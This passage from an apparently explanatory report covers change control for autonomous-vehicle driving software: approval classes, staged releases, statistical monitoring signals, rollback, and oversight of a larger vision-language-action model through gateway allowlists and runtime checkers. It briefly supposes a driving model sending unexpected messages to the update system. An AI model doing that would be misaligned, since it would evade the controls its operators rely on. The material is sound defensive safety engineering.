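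These regulations mainly address outside attackers and poor company procedures. A manufacturer could easily extend its risk assessment to its own driving model and ask what would happen if the model sent unexpected messages to the update system.

### A procedure for changing the software

NHTSA's letter allowing Zoox's demonstrations (NHTSA, 2025) required Zoox to request permission before changing how the vehicles operated, including their capabilities, and to allow 45 days for an answer. A company that releases software every two weeks would have three versions waiting by then if each one needed permission. But the letter also accepted any later software with "at least the same level" of functionality. This wording sets no upper limit, so a company might think that a much more capable driving model needed no permission.

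A better arrangement would settle in advance which changes need approval. The procedure has six steps.

1. **Classify the update by what it could affect.** The developer's intention is a poor guide, since the change behind Waymo's school-bus violations was supposed to improve prediction. A new font on the cabin screen needs little review if the gateway still separates the screen from the brakes. A change to how the car drives needs more, and any new ability, connection or operating condition needs the most.
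2. **Identify the evidence that no longer holds.** Each claim in the safety case should list the parts it depends on, so that engineers can find every claim affected by a changed part.
3. **Retest.** The new version repeats the old scenario tests as well as new ones, because a fix for one problem can bring back another.
4. **Release it to a few vehicles.** If 50 cars in a fleet of 3,000 have the new version, a shared fault reaches fewer than 2% of them.
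5. **Watch stated signals.** The operator sets the limits before the release, when nobody is yet tempted to explain away a bad result.
6. **Withdraw the version if a signal crosses its limit.** A named person should be able to do this without asking the team that built it.

Zoox's letter contains a good starting list of signals. The company had to report unplanned help from remote staff, lost connections longer than 15 seconds, attempts to reach a minimal risk condition, and braking or acceleration above about half the force of gravity. It also had to report any car that blocked a lane for more than two minutes and couldn't proceed without help. It could run no more than 50 vehicles at once until it had submitted a month of data and met with the agency.

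These signals are useful because crashes are too rare to judge a small release by. If 50 cars each drive 150 miles a day, they cover 225,000 miles in a month. At the rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles in the insurers' study of Waymo, we would expect about 0.3 crashes. A version with twice that crash rate would still have a 56% chance of finishing the month without a crash.

Suppose the old version brakes hard once every 2,000 miles. The operator would expect about 112 such events in the month, and could investigate if there were more than 135. Chance alone would cause a false alarm in roughly one month in 50, but a version that braked hard 50% more often would almost certainly exceed that limit. A large drop in hard braking also deserves attention, because the new version may be failing to brake when it should.

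The operator needs to prepare for withdrawing an update before releasing it. An update system should normally refuse old software, since an intruder could reinstall a version with a known weakness, but this also prevents the operator from going back. To allow withdrawal, the system can keep one previous version in protected storage and reinstall it only with a fresh signature from the operator. The cars should change over while parked, a few at a time. If the new version is too dangerous to keep running during a gradual changeover, the operator should first suspend the service and bring the cars to safe stopping places.

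### Replacing the driving model with a larger one

If a company replaces a small path-only model with a 10.5-billion-parameter vision-language-action model, the change belongs in the highest class of update, even if the roads and top speed stay the same. The new model has abilities the old one lacked.

| Existing evidence | What happens to it |
|---|---|
| Proof that the runtime checker keeps a safe following distance | Still holds if the checker's sensing, processor and brakes are unchanged |
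| Inspection of the stop channel and storage lock | Engineers repeat it, because the larger model needs a new computer |
| Scenario tests and crash record | They describe the old model, so testing starts again |
| Claim that no sentence reaches the driving system | Fails if the new model accepts text |
| Search for dangerous abilities | Starts again, with tests for language and programming |
| Claim that nothing carries over between trips | Engineers trace the new model's logs and memory |

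As the first row shows, a separate checker means the company doesn't have to rebuild the entire argument whenever it changes the model. It should still ask whether it needs the larger model, since adding a small component, such as a separate sign reader, would leave much more of the evidence intact.

If the company goes ahead, it could first run the new model in a few cars without connecting it to the controls. Engineers can compare the model's plans with what the car does and review the disagreements. This can reveal that the model overlooks cyclists, but it can't show how other drivers would have reacted if the car had followed those plans, or whether one small mistake would have led to a larger one. The company has to test those cases in simulation and on a closed track before the model drives 50 taxis.

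During that release, the operator should also monitor signals specific to the new model, such as how often the checker rejects its plans and how often its explanation contradicts its path. These need statistical limits, as hard braking does. Some other events should stop the release the first time they happen. If the driving software tries to send a message that isn't on the gateway's list, the gateway should block it and the operator should withdraw the version until engineers know why. Even if the cause is an ordinary programming error, the safety case was wrong about what the software would do.

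### Learning in service

A car that learned on the road would bypass this procedure, because its driving would change without a release. The software version recorded under Regulation 156 would no longer show how a particular car drives, and a month of good results from 50 cars would be weak evidence about the rest of the fleet.

Under the AI Act, when a high-risk system keeps learning, changes that the provider defined in advance and that were part of the original assessment don't count as a substantial modification, so they don't need a new assessment. A vehicle authority could adopt the same compromise for small adjustments. For example, it might allow a car to learn how quickly its own brakes wear, within a range that engineers have fully tested, but not to learn a new way of crossing a junction.

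For larger lessons, the developer can retrain the model and put it through the change procedure like any other update, which might take several weeks. In the meantime, if the cars handle an unfamiliar kind of school bus poorly, the operator can keep them off the bus's route during school hours.
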